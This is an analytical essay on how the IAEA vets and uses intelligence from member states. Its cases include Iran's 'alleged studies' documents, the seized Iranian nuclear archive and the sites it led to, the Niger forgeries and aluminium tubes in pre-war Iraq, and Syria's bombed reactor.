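According to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*, third-party information makes up a very small part of what the agency has. Maslov and Ustinov say it was nevertheless the basis for almost all of the Board's non-compliance decisions, which they list as those on Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Both statements can be true because most of the IAEA's information is routine, and routine information rarely leads to a hidden site.

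The clearest public description of what happens after vetting came in 2009, when press reports suggested that the IAEA was withholding information about Iran. The IAEA (2009) replied that it had described to the Board all third-party information that it had vetted and corroborated and that the supplier had authorised it to share with Iran. It also admitted that it had "limited means" of establishing independently whether such information was true.

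Corroboration guards against bad intelligence. The second condition, the supplier's permission, mainly protects the supplier and in practice gives it a veto. The permission presumably had to cover sharing with Iran because Iran would learn of anything in a report to the Board. So a supplier that wanted to keep its material from Iran also kept it from most of the Board, even if the IAEA had corroborated all of it. When a report contained little, a government without its own intelligence could not tell whether the IAEA had found little or a supplier had refused permission.

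The IAEA has no fixed point at which it shows the evidence to the accused state. It said in 2009 that it shared information with the state concerned after vetting and "to the extent possible", to get clarification. Rauf and Kelley say there is no established process for sharing it with the accused or the Board. North Korea knew within months which two sites the IAEA was asking about, while Iran waited about three years to see the documents against it.

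### Why suppliers blur pictures and keep originals

A sharp satellite photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can capture, which helps other states decide what to hide and how. Hibbs says in *Intel Inside* (2012) that a country may therefore degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate.

For example, if the supplier blurs a satellite picture by merging pixels that are each 10 centimetres across into pixels a metre across, every hundred pixels become one. A large building is still easy to see, but a 30-centimetre pipe may vanish, and the pipe may be what distinguishes a waste store from a warehouse. The merging also removes fine detail that an analyst could use to check for tampering. In 1992 the IAEA could get satellite pictures only through intelligence agencies. By 2011 it listed satellite imagery among the evidence it gathered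 itself, so it could sometimes check a blurred picture against a better one. It still can't buy a picture of a day when no commercial satellite was overhead.

Documents pose a similar problem, because an original letter may have a copy number, stamp or margin note that identifies the office it came from, and perhaps the person who took it. A state can protect that person by supplying a scan or a retyped extract instead. But a laboratory can't test the age of the ink on a scan, and a retyped extract doesn't preserve the signature. The IAEA then has to rely partly on the state's account of its own tests of the original.

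The accused state has even less information. A forged document may contain mistakes in the letterhead, the date format or an official's title, and its supposed authors are best placed to spot them. But a guilty government could use the same details to find the informant and prepare an explanation that fits the evidence. States that supply intelligence have good reason to worry about this, and no disclosure rule can wholly satisfy both them and an innocent state.

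### The "alleged studies"

Member states began telling the IAEA about suspicious activity in Iran in the 1990s. Iran agreed to several "transparency visits", but the IAEA could not confirm any undeclared work. In 2002 member states briefed the IAEA about an enrichment plant that Iran was building at Natanz. A plant under construction is easy to check once inspectors know where it is, and the IAEA confirmed this one early the next year.

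The material that reached the IAEA in 2005 was much harder to check. One member state had supplied more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentation slides and engineering drawings, along with videos. They described three kinds of work in Iran: a project on "green salt", a uranium compound; tests of high explosives; and the redesign of the Shahab 3 missile's nose section for a new payload. The IAEA called the material the "alleged studies documentation".

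Much of this work did not involve nuclear material, so the IAEA's right to ask about it could be disputed. Iran said it had no legal duty to answer. In February 2006 the Board called on Iran to provide access to people, procurement records and some military workshops, beyond what Iran's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol formally required. The Security Council made this access mandatory in July.

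In August 2007, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan for settling the open questions. Between February and May 2008, the IAEA finally shared material from the alleged studies with Iran, which replied with a 117-page assessment. Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but concentrated on faults in the material's form and format. It dismissed the allegations as based on forged documents and fabricated data.

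Originals might have helped to settle the complaint about format. But Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as Director General, told the Board that the IAEA had received much of the material only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies (*Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*). In another statement to the Board, he called on the suppliers to let him share the documents and on Iran to say which parts were factually correct. The request to Iran was reasonable even without originals, because Iran had already accepted some of the details.

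In May 2008 the IAEA also could not show Iran any connection between the uranium project and the missile project, so the new payload might have been a conventional warhead. The IAEA later saw documents that linked the two projects. Jenkins suspects that some governments were tempted to produce evidence to support the studies, but concedes that there is no proof of fabrication.

ElBaradei feared escalating the crisis, so he resisted pressure from Western governments and some of his own staff to report formally on the file's contents. Yukiya Amano, who succeeded him in 2009, reversed this policy and published a summary as an annex to the November 2011 report.

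The annex explains why the IAEA found the information credible. IAEA staff had met the supplier of the alleged studies several times and questioned it about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten member states had provided other information, including financial records, travel details and papers on procurement. The IAEA had also used its own inspections, open sources and interviews. The information from all these sources was consistent on the technical content, the people and organisations involved, and the dates.

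Some of the allegations had much better support than others. Iran told the IAEA that it had developed fast detonators for civil and conventional military purposes, and that it could fire two or three of them within about a microsecond of each other. The IAEA acknowledged that such uses exist but are few, so there was good evidence that Iran had developed the detonators but much less evidence of their purpose.

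The IAEA also learned that a foreign expert had helped Iran with a system for setting off an explosive charge evenly over its whole surface, which this type of nuclear bomb needs. It confirmed through three separate routes, including the expert himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make tiny industrial diamonds with explosives. A member state told the IAEA that he had spent much of his career working on this technology in another country's weapons programme.

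The evidence was weakest for the most incriminating step. According to one member state, Iran used the system in a large explosive experiment near Marivan in 2003. The IAEA noted that the explosives' dimensions were consistent with those of the missile payload in the alleged studies. This match is suggestive, but a competent forger would also have produced it. The IAEA did not report having seen the test site or spoken to anyone who took part.

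Several suppliers could also have been repeating the same source, so their number is less reassuring than it seems. The IAEA described its sources as independent, but the annex did not name the supplying states, so a government reading it had to trust the IAEA on this.

The IAEA judged the information "overall, credible", which applied to the file as a whole rather than to each item. It concluded that Iran had run a structured programme of work relevant to a nuclear weapon until late 2003, and that some activities might still be going on. The claim about the earlier programme was fairly convincing, because part of the support came from Iran's own admissions and from people the IAEA had interviewed. There was less evidence that activities had continued, and the IAEA acknowledged that its information about the period after 2003 was more limited.

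The Board responded to the annex by calling on Iran and the IAEA to intensify their dialogue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. In its final assessment of December 2015, the IAEA (2015) repeated that it had found the information in the annex credible overall. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter, ten years after the documents had arrived. Less than three years later, Israel announced that it had seized Iran's nuclear archive.

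## What happened after Israel gave the IAEA material from Iran's nuclear archive?

On the night of 31 January 2018, Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in southern Tehran, cut open its safes and took a large part of Iran's records of its past nuclear weapons work. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, disclosed the raid on television on 30 April. He said Israel had 55,000 pages and another 55,000 files on 183 compact discs, and promised to share the material with the IAEA.

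Eight days later, Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear program and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Trump had been threatening for months to leave, so the archive may have had little effect on his decision. But Israel had held the papers for three months and chose to reveal them just before he decided.

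### How good was the material?

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities* reports that Israel shared the archive with the IAEA, and that an American official confirmed in March 2019 that the agency was evaluating it. The IAEA has not discussed the archive publicly. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) write in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* that the agency has all of it, but only Israel knows exactly what its agents took.

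American and British intelligence officials compared the documents with material from earlier spies and defectors, and told reporters in 2018 that they believed the archive was genuine. Scholars from Harvard's Belfer Center examined samples in Israel in January 2019 and also treated them as genuine. *Neutron Source*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, uses archive documents to trace Iran's work on a neutron initiator, the small part at the centre of a bomb that starts the chain reaction.

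It would be very hard to forge tens of thousands of pages that agree with one another and with older intelligence, but much easier to add a few false pages to a genuine collection or leave out a few awkward ones. The outside experts saw only what Israel chose to show them. The IAEA, unlike the experts, could check some of the material by asking to visit the places it concerned.

### Turquzabad

The IAEA later asked about four locations that Iran had never declared. The best known was a warehouse in the Turquzabad district of Tehran. Netanyahu pressed the IAEA to inspect it in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2018. Israel probably learned about the warehouse from a source other than the archive, because the archive recorded work from years earlier and Netanyahu was talking about what Iran was storing at the time.

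The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), one of many reports with that title, gives the most detailed public account of the evidence on all four locations. Commercial satellite pictures showed items leaving Turquzabad between mid-July and mid-August 2018, after Israel had disclosed the raid but before Netanyahu's speech, so the speech did not prompt the clearance, though the raid may have. From early November the pictures showed scraping and landscaping.

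The IAEA questioned Iran about the warehouse in January 2019, and inspectors took samples there in February, which they could do because Iran was provisionally applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors usually take environmental samples by wiping surfaces with a clean cloth, and a laboratory can then find and analyse uranium particles on it that are too small to see. The particles' chemical form can show that the uranium has been processed, and their mix of isotopes can show whether it has been enriched.

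The samples contained processed natural uranium that might have come from conversion, the chemical step between ore and enrichment. Later analysis also found slightly depleted uranium and low-enriched uranium with traces of uranium-236, an isotope that forms in reactors. The IAEA said these particles resembled ones it had previously found in Iran on imported centrifuge parts.

Iranian officials first suggested that a private company might have used the warehouse to store equipment from a uranium mine. That could explain natural uranium but not enriched uranium, which mines do not produce. In 2022 Iran offered only one new explanation, that a third party might have contaminated the site as sabotage. The *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) described an industrial area with depots for detergents, food and scrap, where a tenant had altered the ground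 slightly at the landlord's request.

The IAEA concluded that containers at the warehouse had held nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both. It also assessed that some containers had left intact for an unknown location in 2018. Iran told the agency in August 2023 that it had dismantled all the containers on the spot and would say where the pieces were, but it had not disclosed their location by February 2025.

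### Varamin

At the next location, Varamin, Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004. The IAEA had information that Iran might have processed uranium ore there. It sent Iran questions in August 2019, with photographs and other supporting documents, and got no answer. In January 2020 it asked to visit Varamin and another site, Marivan, and Iran refused. Inspectors got into both sites only after Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General since December 2019, reached an agreement with Iran in August 2020.

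The samples from Varamin contained processed uranium, even though Iran had cleared the site 16 years earlier. Iran said the site had produced sodium sulphate, an industrial salt, until 2004. The IAEA replied that neither satellite pictures from 1999 to 2004 nor the samples supported this. Iran's mission objected that not finding sodium sulphate doesn't prove that nobody made it. This is fair, but it doesn't explain the uranium, which Iran again suggested was the result of sabotage.

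In a 2022 report, the IAEA assessed that Varamin had been a pilot plant for turning ore into uranium oxide between 1999 and 2003, and "possibly" for making small amounts of two other compounds, including the gas that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a later report with the same title, dropped the word "possibly", although inspectors had not been back. The agency may have analysed its evidence further or received more, but a government comparing the two reports could not tell which.

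The IAEA also concluded that containers from Varamin had ended up at Turquzabad. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency added in May 2025 that Iran had sorted the containers by how contaminated they were and considered five of the 13 "essential". This detail presumably came from Iranian records, since swabs could not show how Iran had classified a container two decades earlier.

### Marivan

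The IAEA's 2011 annex had placed a large explosive experiment near Marivan, a town close to the Iraqi border. The site that inspectors reached in 2020 was near Abadeh, several hundred kilometres away, and "Marivan" was only a name for it. If the annex was describing work at this site, its information was partly right but of little use for finding the place.

The IAEA had information, including photographs, that Iran had tested explosives outdoors there in 2003 and had been preparing to use neutron detectors. Those detectors would be useful in a "cold test", in which engineers set off a complete bomb with natural or depleted uranium in place of the weapons-grade core.

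Satellite pictures showed buildings at the site being demolished from July 2019, immediately after the IAEA had told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. By the IAEA's dates, this was before it first asked about the site, in August 2019, and before it first requested access, in January 2020. Albright and colleagues instead attribute the demolition to a first request for access in 2019. If Iran was destroying evidence, it had guessed that the IAEA would ask about this site next, perhaps because it knew what Israel had taken from the safes.

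Iran gave the IAEA innocent explanations for the site, saying that a foreign organisation had run a mine there until 1994, that the bunkers had sheltered bomb disposal crews, and that a private buyer had knocked down the buildings for scrap metal. Satellite pictures contradicted Iran's claim that nothing had happened in part of the site between 1994 and 2018. Iran also called the photographs of the bunkers fabricated, although they matched both the satellite pictures and what the inspectors had seen.

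The inspectors' samples again contained processed uranium. In 2023, Iran said that the mine's operators had also run a chemical laboratory, and the IAEA accepted this as a possible explanation for depleted uranium at the site. The agency stopped treating the matter as outstanding but did not change its assessment of the explosive tests. In May 2025 it went further and assessed that Iran had carried out four tests there with full-scale hemispherical systems for compressing a bomb's core. It had no information that Iran had carried out the cold test.

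### Lavisan-Shian and the missing uranium

The IAEA took no new samples at Lavisan-Shian, a former weapons programme headquarters in Tehran. It had indications that in 2003 someone in Iran had drilled into a disc of natural uranium metal and processed the shavings, but at first it did not know where. In July 2019 it sent Iran questions about the disc, with photographs. It later identified the place as Lavisan-Shian, which Iran had levelled in 2003 and 2004.

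The IAEA had already visited the site in June 2004. Albright and colleagues say the clean-up was so thorough that sampling was impossible, but an Iranian note, published by Iran Watch as *Explanatory Note*, says inspectors took soil and plant samples and found no contamination. Neither account is much help with the disc, because a clean sample from ground Iran had cleared would prove little. The agency decided another visit would be pointless.

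Inspectors went instead to a declared laboratory in Tehran where Iran had made similar discs. They could not find the disc they were looking for, and they could not rule out that Iran had melted it down and recast it. The IAEA still assessed that Iran had drilled at least one of ten discs, which together weighed about 10 kilograms, and had chemically processed the resulting flakes at least twice. In May 2025 it said Iran had done this to make neutron initiators, which Iran had tested in scaled-down explosive systems.

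The IAEA told Iran in January 2022 that the matter was "no longer outstanding". The agency had given up on it because Iran was supplying little information, the site no longer existed and nearly two decades had passed. It still held that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement by not declaring the work.

Iran's own uranium accounts provided some independent support. When Iran dissolved uranium waste and metal from the laboratory, inspectors measured less uranium than Iran had declared. In May 2024 the IAEA told Iran that some uranium from metal-making experiments between 1995 and 2000 was missing, and that measurement error could not explain the gap. Iran's mission says the laboratory's material had been under IAEA seal since 2003. That doesn't rule out earlier removal, but the shortfall doesn't show where the uranium went.

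### Iran's case

Iran has argued throughout that it did not have to answer questions based on intelligence. Press TV (2020), Iran's state broadcaster, reported that in March 2020 the country's mission in Vienna said that forwarding papers based on "fabricated information" from intelligence services was inconsistent with the IAEA's Statute and Iran's agreements. Iran had already told the agency that it would not recognise any allegation about past activities, because the Board had closed that subject in December 2015.

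Iran's mission explained the objection to Israel as a source more fully in 2025. The mission said that Israel was Iran's declared enemy, had assassinated Iranian nuclear scientists and sabotaged nuclear sites, and had never joined the NPT, although it had nuclear weapons. Iran concluded that the IAEA could not rely on material from Israel and still claim to be impartial.

The complaint that Israel's position is unfair is justified, because Israel can supply accusations to a system whose inspectors have no right to search Israel for undeclared weapons work. This gives other states a reason to distrust Israel's motives, but no reason to think the samples were wrong. Iran's safeguards agreement also obliges it to answer the inspectors' questions. If a state could ignore any question prompted by espionage, it could ignore most questions about hidden sites, which inspectors rarely discover without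 help.

Iran's claim that the Board settled the matter in 2015 is weaker. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* points out that the Board had closed an inquiry into weapons work, while the later questions were about whether Iran had declared all its nuclear material. Some undeclared material may still exist, so where it is still matters even if the weapons work ended in 2003.

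The sabotage theory is hard to dismiss because Israel had the motive and evidently had agents in Tehran. Iran said in June 2025 that its security services had found new clues. But the saboteurs would have had to contaminate at least two places before inspectors arrived, using particles plausible for each. The IAEA also reported that particles at Turquzabad matched the signature of particles at the laboratory with the missing uranium. Iran said it had received no information about this match. It also admitted that it could not explain particles enriched to as much as 18 percent, and noted that the IAEA couldn't either.

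Iran made a better complaint about procedure, saying it had first learned of several claims from the final report, including those about neutron initiators and gas cylinders at Varamin. If so, it had no chance to answer them before the Board read them. Iran's broader claim that it never received detailed information is hard to accept, since the IAEA (2020) recorded attaching such information to each of its first three letters, which Iran did not answer.

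### Was the IAEA too slow?

Israel and its supporters made the opposite complaint, that the IAEA was too cautious with good information. The dates partly support them. The first visits to Varamin and Marivan came about 28 months after Netanyahu's disclosure, and for about the first 15 of those months the IAEA had not asked Iran about either place. Iran caused most of the remaining delay by leaving the IAEA's questions unanswered and then refusing access.

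The IAEA had reason to take its time, since it had tens of thousands of foreign-language documents to assess, and asking about the wrong building would have strengthened Iran's claim that Israel was directing the inquiry. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2020) states that all such information went through "an extensive and rigorous corroboration process", as it would for any other country.

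Delay did more harm at some sites than at others. At Varamin, uranium particles were still there 16 years after the demolition, so another year made little difference. At Turquzabad, the containers could be trucked away, and some were gone before Netanyahu spoke publicly about the warehouse. A faster inspection there might have found the equipment itself instead of traces of it.

Albright and colleagues also think the inquiry was too narrow. They count roughly 15 other major sites in the archive and criticise the IAEA for not combining them with the four in a single assessment of the weapons programme. They also wanted it to say more about Fordow, the underground enrichment plant, which they say Iran began as part of that programme. The IAEA had good reason to focus on places where nuclear material might be missing, since its mandate is clearest there. But this left most member states with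 a partial picture of what the archive contained.

### Iran's copies of the IAEA's papers

Iran had been collecting intelligence on the inspectors too. At the end of May 2022, about a week before the Board was due to vote on Iran, Israeli prime minister Naftali Bennett published papers that Israel had found in the archive, and said Iran had stolen them from the IAEA years earlier.

In its May 2025 report, the IAEA said it had conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired highly confidential agency documents. According to Albright and colleagues, these included questions that inspectors were planning to ask, and the IAEA warned that this might undermine safeguards. The agency did not explain how Iran had obtained the documents. Iran's mission called the accusation slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof.

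If the accusation is right, Iran could have prepared its answers and cleaned up sites before inspectors asked about them. Intelligence services would also have another reason to withhold material from the IAEA, since a document the agency keeps from Iran might reach Tehran anyway. Most other member states would have known less about the inquiry than Iran did.

### From questions to a finding of non-compliance

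The Board called on Iran to cooperate in June 2020 and passed further critical resolutions in June and November 2022 and June 2024. During the same years, Iran reduced inspectors' access. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, a month after the IAEA sent it the results from Varamin and Marivan. Iran's parliament had ordered this step in response to the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal and the return of sanctions, so the results probably did not cause it.

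The connection was closer in September 2023, when Iran barred several experienced inspectors. Iran's mission later said this was a response to political action by three European states on the Board. The IAEA accepted that Iran had the formal right to bar them, but said the decision had seriously affected inspections, especially at enrichment plants. Iran pointed out that 125 inspectors were still working in the IAEA's dedicated verification office.

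In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment, which he delivered on 31 May 2025. Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025) quotes its main conclusion, that three of the locations, and possibly others, were part of an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s. Albright and colleagues identify the three as Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin, and Turquzabad as the later storage site. The assessment found no credible indications of a current programme of this kind, as Iran quickly pointed out.

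On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Of its 35 members, 19 voted for the resolution, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The resolution based the finding on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities. As with North Korea in 1993, the Board could condemn the lack of cooperation without ruling on each piece of intelligence, so a member that doubted Israel's documents could still vote for the resolution. Albright and colleagues had wanted the Board to also refer Iran to the Security Council.

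### The strikes and the loss of access

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. A campaign on this scale takes far more than a day to prepare, so the vote can't have prompted it, although it may have made the date more convenient. By then the main source of alarm was Iran's enrichment of uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, which the IAEA knew about from its own inspections of declared plants, not from the archive inquiry. Without the archive, the IAEA would probably not have found Iran non-compliant in June 2025, but the war might well have happened anyway.

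The strikes immediately disrupted verification. On 12 June, the day of the Board's vote, Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel when the bombing began. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on procedures for restarting inspections. Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by 19 November (IAEA, 2025). The Associated Press later reported that they had inspected only the Bushehr nuclear power plant since June 2025, which conflicts with Grossi's account. On 20 November the Board demanded information about Iran's uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

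In February 2026 the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran replied that the site had come under illegal attack. On 26 February Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped once more.

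Inspectors went back to Bushehr in June and September 2026 but not to the bombed facilities. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the first strikes began, nearly all of which inspectors had verified. Grossi has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency no longer knows where the uranium is, or exactly where the new Isfahan enrichment plant is.

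Iran says inspections can't return to normal while it is under threat of attack. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran asked the IAEA to ensure that nobody could misuse what inspectors learned. The worry is understandable because Iran's declared facilities have been bombed, but its refusal keeps the stockpile hidden from everyone else.

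At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Najafi is right that the attacks interrupted the inspections twice, but they do not explain why Iran left the IAEA's questions about Varamin and Marivan unanswered in 2019.

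### What depended on the documents, and what on the samples

Without information from Israel, inspectors would have had little reason to swab a warehouse in Turquzabad or a patch of cleared ground at Varamin, and they would probably never have found the uranium. If the swabs had shown no uranium, the IAEA would have had little evidence beyond disputed papers and satellite pictures, and Iran's claim of fabrication would have seemed much more credible.

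The samples from Turquzabad also contained particles with altered isotopes, which the IAEA's account of Varamin could not explain. The agency says these particles must have come from another location, which it has not identified. A forger supporting a false story would have less reason to plant evidence that did not fit the story than evidence that did. This makes Turquzabad the best supported of the four cases, even though Iran had removed the containers.

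The samples could not show what the uranium was for. The claims about neutron initiators and implosion tests depend mainly on documents and photographs, and the uranium found at Marivan became weaker evidence after Iran gave its explanation about the laboratory. The claims are still credible because they fit much of what the IAEA had learned from other sources before 2015. But a government that distrusts Israel could reasonably accept that Iran hid uranium at Varamin and Turquzabad while reserving judgment on exactly what Iran tested at Marivan.

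Israel decided when to disclose the raid, talk about the warehouse and publish the stolen IAEA papers, and at least two of these disclosures came days before an important decision. The IAEA chose which sites to pursue, but only from the material it had received. Iran controlled when inspectors got in, and had often cleared the site by then. Most of the Board's members had no control over any of this; they could read the IAEA's conclusions about four locations, but could not know whether the archive also contained pages that would have helped Iran.

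## When has supplied intelligence been wrong, selective or a cover for spying?

Israel's archive led inspectors to uranium, but states have also given inspectors forged documents, told them about a secret reactor only after it had been destroyed, and used inspections as cover for spying. The best documented case of false intelligence comes from the months before the Iraq war of 2003, when the United States argued that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. Its argument relied heavily on the claims that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger and that it wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges.

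### The Niger documents

In late 2001 and early 2002 the CIA circulated three reports about a deal in which Niger would send uranium to Iraq. The reports came from a foreign intelligence service, which the press later identified as Italy's, and the second included a purported text of the agreement. The State Department's intelligence bureau judged in March 2002 that the claim was not credible. In October an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome copies of documents about the deal, and the bureau warned other agencies that it seriously doubted the documents were authentic.

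Officials used the claim in public anyway. On 19 December 2002 the State Department accused Iraq of leaving its efforts to buy uranium from Niger out of a declaration to the UN. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the IAEA immediately asked for the evidence, but the United States did not supply it until 4 February 2003. By then President George W. Bush, citing the British government, had told Congress that Iraq had recently sought uranium in Africa.

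The IAEA needed only 27 days with the documents to conclude that they were not authentic. ElBaradei, then its Director General, explained the method to the UN Security Council on 7 March in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. His staff questioned Iraq and Niger, which both denied the deal, but they probably would have denied a real one too. The staff then compared the form, contents and signatures of the documents with letters from Niger's government. The documents mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday, and cited an outdated legal provision. Outside experts agreed with the IAEA's conclusion.

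This check was simple, but it required copies of the suspect documents and genuine letters to compare them with. The IAEA could not give Iran copies of the "alleged studies" documents for such a comparison.

The forgers also had a real event to build on. Iraq told the IAEA that one of its officials had visited Niger in February 1999, and suggested that this visit might have prompted the reports. The IAEA vets tips partly by checking whether they fit what it already knows, and the visit would have made the forgery seem more credible on that test.

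Counting the governments that made the same claim would have been just as misleading. In November 2002 a French official told the State Department that France had information about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger and believed it. The following March, the United States learned that the French had relied on the same forged documents. British officials continued to say that they had separate, reliable intelligence, but Britain has not disclosed it. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which searched for banned weapons, found no evidence that Iraq had tried to buy uranium abroad.

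American officials were more careful with the IAEA than with the public. When they handed over the documents, they said that they could not confirm the reports and had questions about some of the claims, a warning that Bush had not given Congress. The CIA's *Iraq* (2003), a paper of 11 March, records this warning and accepts the IAEA's finding that the documents were forged.

### The aluminium tubes

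American agencies were right that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across, and they had samples from a shipment seized in 2001. The CIA thought Iraq would use them as rotors, the fast-spinning cylinders inside centrifuges. The Energy Department, which had most of the American government's nuclear expertise, thought they were for artillery rockets.

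The tubes had the same dimensions as those in a rocket Iraq had been making in 1996, probably copied from an Italian design. In September 2002 the CIA rejected an officer's suggestion that it obtain the Italian specifications, on the grounds that it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges. It dismissed Iraq's explanation that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story. But Iraq would have said this whether or not it was true, so the statement was not evidence either way. American agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and their analysts were anxious not to be fooled again.

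At the IAEA's request, Iraq provided design documents, purchase records and committee minutes, and the agency interviewed the people involved. The records and interviews explained why Iraq wanted tubes made to such exact dimensions, which American analysts had found suspicious. Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a few imported rockets. Their early copies had little success, and a series of committees then changed the specifications.

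A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to manage the redesign needed to make them suitable. ElBaradei said the IAEA would keep investigating, which was sensible because many of the documents came from the Iraqi government, which was itself under suspicion.

### What is a tip worth?

The Iraqi case shows why an inspectorate has to consider both how often a supplier is right and how often it would accuse an innocent state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspectorate watches 2,000 sites and that 100 of them, or 5 percent, hide a violation. It receives tips on 50 of the guilty sites and, through honest mistakes, on 95 of the 1,900 innocent ones, or 5 percent. A site named in a tip then has about a 34 percent chance of hiding a violation.

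Now suppose the supplier is an enemy of the accused states and passes on weak or invented material, and so sends tips on 20 percent of the innocent sites. There are still 50 correct tips, but 380 mistaken ones, so the chance that a tip is correct falls to about 12 percent, even though the tips might look identical to the first supplier's.

An inspectorate can seldom measure how often a supplier would accuse an innocent state, but it may know something about the supplier's motives. Jenkins repeats the writer Gareth Porter's claim that German intelligence got the "alleged studies" from a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group hostile to Iran's government. If the claim is true, the documents could still be genuine, but the inspectorate would have reason to start closer to the lower figure.

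The inspectorate then visits the site and takes a sample. Suppose samples test positive at 70 percent of guilty sites and 2 percent of innocent ones, so a positive result is 35 times as likely at a guilty site. Of the sites the honest supplier named, about 35 guilty and 2 innocent ones would test positive, so a site that tests positive has about a 95 percent chance of being guilty. For the hostile supplier's tips, the numbers are 35 and about 8, and the chance is about 82 percent. Before the sample, a government that trusted the supplier would have thought a violation three times as likely as a government that did not, but after a positive result both would think it very likely.

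The sample has this effect only because it is independent of the tip. A second report copied from the same forged papers, like the French one, adds no evidence. An analyst who mistook it for a separate tip with the honest supplier's error rates would raise their estimate from 34 percent to 84 percent.

Samples are also not independent evidence if the accuser could have contaminated the site. Iran is in effect claiming this when it says that saboteurs contaminated the warehouse at Turquzabad. If planted uranium raised the share of innocent sites that test positive from 2 to 20 percent, a positive sample would raise the probability that a hostile supplier's tip is true only from 12 to about 32 percent. Inspectors therefore need to ask who could have reached a site before them.

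### The inspectors were right and the war went ahead

Corroboration worked for the nuclear claims in 2003. The IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites in just over three months. It found no sign of nuclear work in the buildings that satellite images had shown to be new or rebuilt since 1998. It also exposed the forged documents, and the Iraq Survey Group later agreed with its view of the tubes. ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived weapons programme. He and the IAEA won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2005, which Hibbs attributes partly to this judgment.

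The IAEA's findings did not prevent the war. On 16 March Vice President Dick Cheney said that the IAEA was wrong, and the invasion began three days later. The United States also accused Iraq of having chemical and biological weapons, which were outside the IAEA's remit, so clearing Iraq of the nuclear charge would have left much of the American case in place. But the findings had so little effect mainly because the United States was not obliged to accept them and, like any state with its own intelligence and army, could reach its own conclusion and act on it.

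The inspectors' work was more useful to governments that opposed the war. According to the Arms Control Association, Russia and France argued in a memorandum of 24 February that there was no evidence Iraq had illicit weapons and that inspections were producing results. China supported them. Without inspectors in Iraq, these governments would have had little besides their own doubts to counter the American claims.

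### Syria's reactor: told too late

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert. The United States waited until April 2008 to tell the IAEA that Syria had been secretly building a nuclear reactor there. Schulte (2010), in *Uncovering Syria’s Covert Reactor*, writes that North Korea helped build it and that it closely resembled the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium for weapons.

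By the time inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had bulldozed much of a nearby hill over the remains and put up a new building on top. Syrian officials refused to answer questions about the destroyed building or suspicious purchases, or to let inspectors visit three other sites. The IAEA later obtained commercial satellite pictures that appeared to show clean-up work at all three.

The inspectors took samples at the bombed site, and laboratories found particles of processed uranium of a type that Syria had not declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions. They were not depleted uranium, the kind that some munitions contain, and the IAEA judged Syria's explanation unlikely. In August 2008 inspectors found more unexplained particles at a declared research reactor in Damascus.

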